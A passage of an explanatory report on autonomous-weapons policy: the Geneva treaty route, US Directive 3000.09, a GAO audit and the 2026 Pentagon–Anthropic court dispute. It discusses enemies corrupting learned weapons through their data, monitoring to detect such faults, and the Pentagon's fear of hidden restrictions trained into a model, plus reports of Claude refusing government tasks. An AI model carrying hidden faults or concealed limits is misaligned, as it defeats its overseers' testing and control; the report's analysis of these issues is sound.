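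Treaties without the main military powers have a mixed record. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has no nuclear-armed members. Even the landmine treaty weakened in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. A state that feels exposed may be less willing to give up a weapon when a neighbour is using it than in peacetime.

Weapons that learn would also be harder to monitor than mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but they can't tell by looking at a sentry post whether its model is frozen or still learning. They would need access to its software and update records, which governments guard closely. A treaty among willing states could give its members a common standard for testing and reviewing their own weapons, but it would do much less to stop an outsider from fielding a learning weapon in secret.

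Panama suggested looking at a route within the convention. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, and at least 18, can call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September could call one. However, Russia could attend and object there too. Under Article 8, the conference may agree on a protocol "with the full participation of all States represented", and the parties have a strong habit of deciding by consensus.

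The case for leaving the CCW is therefore stronger if states want clear binding rules for many countries soon than if they want to restrain the armies most likely to field these weapons. States could also use both forums. They could spend the two years in Geneva agreeing on definitions and duties, then take that text to the General Assembly if Russia or another party blocks its adoption in 2028.

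## United States rules and the dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, separate from the international talks in Geneva. The current version is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In 2026 the department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disputed whether a supplier may prohibit the use of its model in such weapons.

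### What the directive covers

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon nearly matches the Geneva one and includes weapons that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. As in the Geneva talks, a general type of target doesn't count as a specific group.

A weapon that finds and ranks targets for an operator still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. The definition sets no minimum time for that decision and no requirements for what the operator must be able to see.

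Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense. It doesn't apply to police, border forces or the CIA, which has played an active role in drone strikes abroad.

The directive's main standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the 2023 revision kept this wording, which had long been central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 text, and the Arms Control Association objected that the directive still didn't explain "appropriate".

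Other clauses make the standard more specific. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching it off. But the directive doesn't require anyone to look at a vehicle before the weapon fires at it.

### Senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that testing covers realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions", and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

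Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Nor do some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. If a supervisor could stop the imaginary sentry post, the Pentagon might argue that it needs no senior review because a pickup is equipment, even though the pickup has a driver. A post that fired at people on foot, or that nobody could stop, would clearly need the review.

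The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive's separate testing rules would still apply, but the three officials wouldn't have to examine the results.

### When a weapon changes or an enemy interferes

The directive's rules refer to AI and algorithms but don't mention machine learning by name. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Smaller changes made after the first operational tests still require further testing to check that critical safety features haven't degraded.

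Officials could disagree about whether retraining changes the algorithm, because it may change millions of numbers in a model while leaving the program that uses them the same. Under the testing rule, a model retrained every 90 days should get at least some testing each time. Like the Geneva clause on mission changes, the rule is much harder to apply to a post that adjusts its estimate of normal speed after every vehicle.

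The directive goes further than the Geneva texts on enemy interference. It requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries" and their AI to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Its definition of failure includes errors caused by decoys and other enemy actions. Before a weapon is fielded, the reviewers must also verify that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, use and "data inputs" that could lead to failures.

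This monitoring rule comes closest to addressing benign demonstrations. If a pickup starts arriving at 60 km/h every morning, the data inputs change, and a careful analyst might notice, even though the recordings wouldn't show the driver's intention.

The directive also requires proof that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. That helps once someone has noticed the behaviour. But the faster developers train a weapon on new data, the less time they have to check whether an enemy has influenced the data.

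### The update ordered in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive updated to reflect advances in AI, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). In his memorandum, he told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that the memorandum also calls for systems that are reliable, controllable and protected from unauthorised interference. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its policy.

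The update has revived an argument about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating them and writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. One difficulty is that the directive defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do but semi-autonomous ones by what someone *intends* them to do. A drone might be able to choose its own targets while its developers intend it to strike only those an operator has marked. The directive partly addresses this by requiring review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but officials would still need to decide whether an unused ability counts as a mode.

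Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it may show where policy is heading. Bloomberg reviewed the doctrine, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the report, the doctrine anticipates AI starting actions while people monitor it, and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current practice, so the reply doesn't contradict the doctrine, which concerns the future. But the directive doesn't require a human in the loop for every strike.

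In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that guidance issued two months later set deadlines for establishing it. Also in October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to put safeguards in the 2027 defence bill. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite itself.

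### What government auditors found

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon develops AI. It surveyed ten officials about ten projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, gives these results:

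- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The tenets, which come from a 2021 memo, encourage oversight, verification and real-time monitoring but aren't binding. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow them. Some projects were at an early stage, so "don't know" may mean only that nobody had planned the monitoring yet. Ten projects out of more than 300 are also too few to show how common these problems are across the department.

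Still, uncertainty about monitoring is worrying because monitoring gives the army another chance to detect a corrupted model that earlier tests missed. It only helps if it includes the right checks. A log of the sentry post's alarms, for example, wouldn't reveal that the post had learned to ignore fast pickups.

Mock attacks could reveal it. Suppose the post now misses 30 percent of attacks by a fast pickup, and each result is independent of the others. A single mock attack has a 30 percent chance of exposing the fault. Six have a chance of

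1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88 percent

These tests need people to organise them and study the results. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach staff about the tenets, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The GAO recommended addressing the understaffing and defining more clearly who oversees AI. The department agreed but hadn't made the changes by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

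### How the dispute with Anthropic began

Claude is a large language model, trained on huge datasets to find patterns in language, and it can carry out tasks with other software. An enemy couldn't corrupt it through behaviour such as driving past a checkpoint. The dispute is still relevant because it raises two questions that apply to any learned weapon: whether the model is reliable enough, and who is entitled to judge that.

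The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed military uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

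In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allowed practices that existing law hadn't been written to address. It also said that giving up its limits would contradict its values. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

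The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations its software could support. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

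In a memo setting out the department's case, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The court record doesn't show what the executive's concern was, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

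Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes the broader case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that commanders face operational uncertainty if a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern is reasonable even if the company acts in good faith, because an army can't safely plan around software that might not carry out an order.

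### Two courts, two results

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California granted a preliminary injunction in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
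|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon excluded it for refusing a contract term |
| Fair procedure | The government violated Anthropic's rights | The notice and the chance to respond were enough |
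| Result | The designation was unlawful | The designation stands |

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once it was running on military systems. The company couldn't alter the model, shut it down or see what users asked it. A deployed Claude model stays fixed, so Anthropic can only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose much broader penalties.

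The D.C. Circuit majority focused on what Anthropic does before deployment. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it read "manipulate" to include training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority as crediting Anthropic with "noble intentions". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes passages in which the court pointed to tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users. The court found it reasonable to worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

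Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and hadn't meant it for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

The two courts' views of the facts conflict less than their rulings do. Anthropic may be unable to change a deployed model but still able to train limits into the next one. The rulings differ mainly because the courts applied different laws, although they also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.

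On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) judged that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

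### Reliability and the right to decide

Neither case depended on whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. Answering that question well would require tests in realistic conditions, with people trying to deceive the system. Anthropic could be right about Claude's limits, and the Pentagon wrong, even if the decision belongs to the government and Anthropic has no right to impose those limits on an army.

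A use may be lawful even though a particular model performs it badly. Directive 3000.09 is meant to catch such problems through testing and senior review. The Pentagon can argue that its officials should judge whether a model is reliable enough because they answer to an elected government, while Anthropic can reply that a developer knows its model's weaknesses best. The directive is also a weaker guarantee than a contract, since the Pentagon can waive the senior review or rewrite the rules without asking the supplier.

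"Veto" can mean several different powers. If a contract rules out a use in advance, the army can plan for that and buy another model. A supplier that could switch off a weapon in battle would be far more dangerous, but the California record contains no evidence that Anthropic could do this. The real-time exceptions that Michael described would have given the company a say during operations, but only over uses the contract already prohibited. Limits trained into a model fall between these cases, because the army may not discover them until the model refuses a task.

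By May, according to Anthropic's lawyers, the Pentagon was focusing on such limits. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes their brief, which says Hegseth now feared that Anthropic would secretly add restrictions before deployment that the department's tests might miss. This resembles the fear of a backdoor. However, Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and such sabotage is technically possible with any supplier.

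Replacing Anthropic doesn't remove the need to look for hidden faults. The next supplier may accept "all lawful uses" and still deliver a model that someone has corrupted without the supplier's knowledge. If that supplier also can't see how the military uses its model, only the department will be able to notice the errors.
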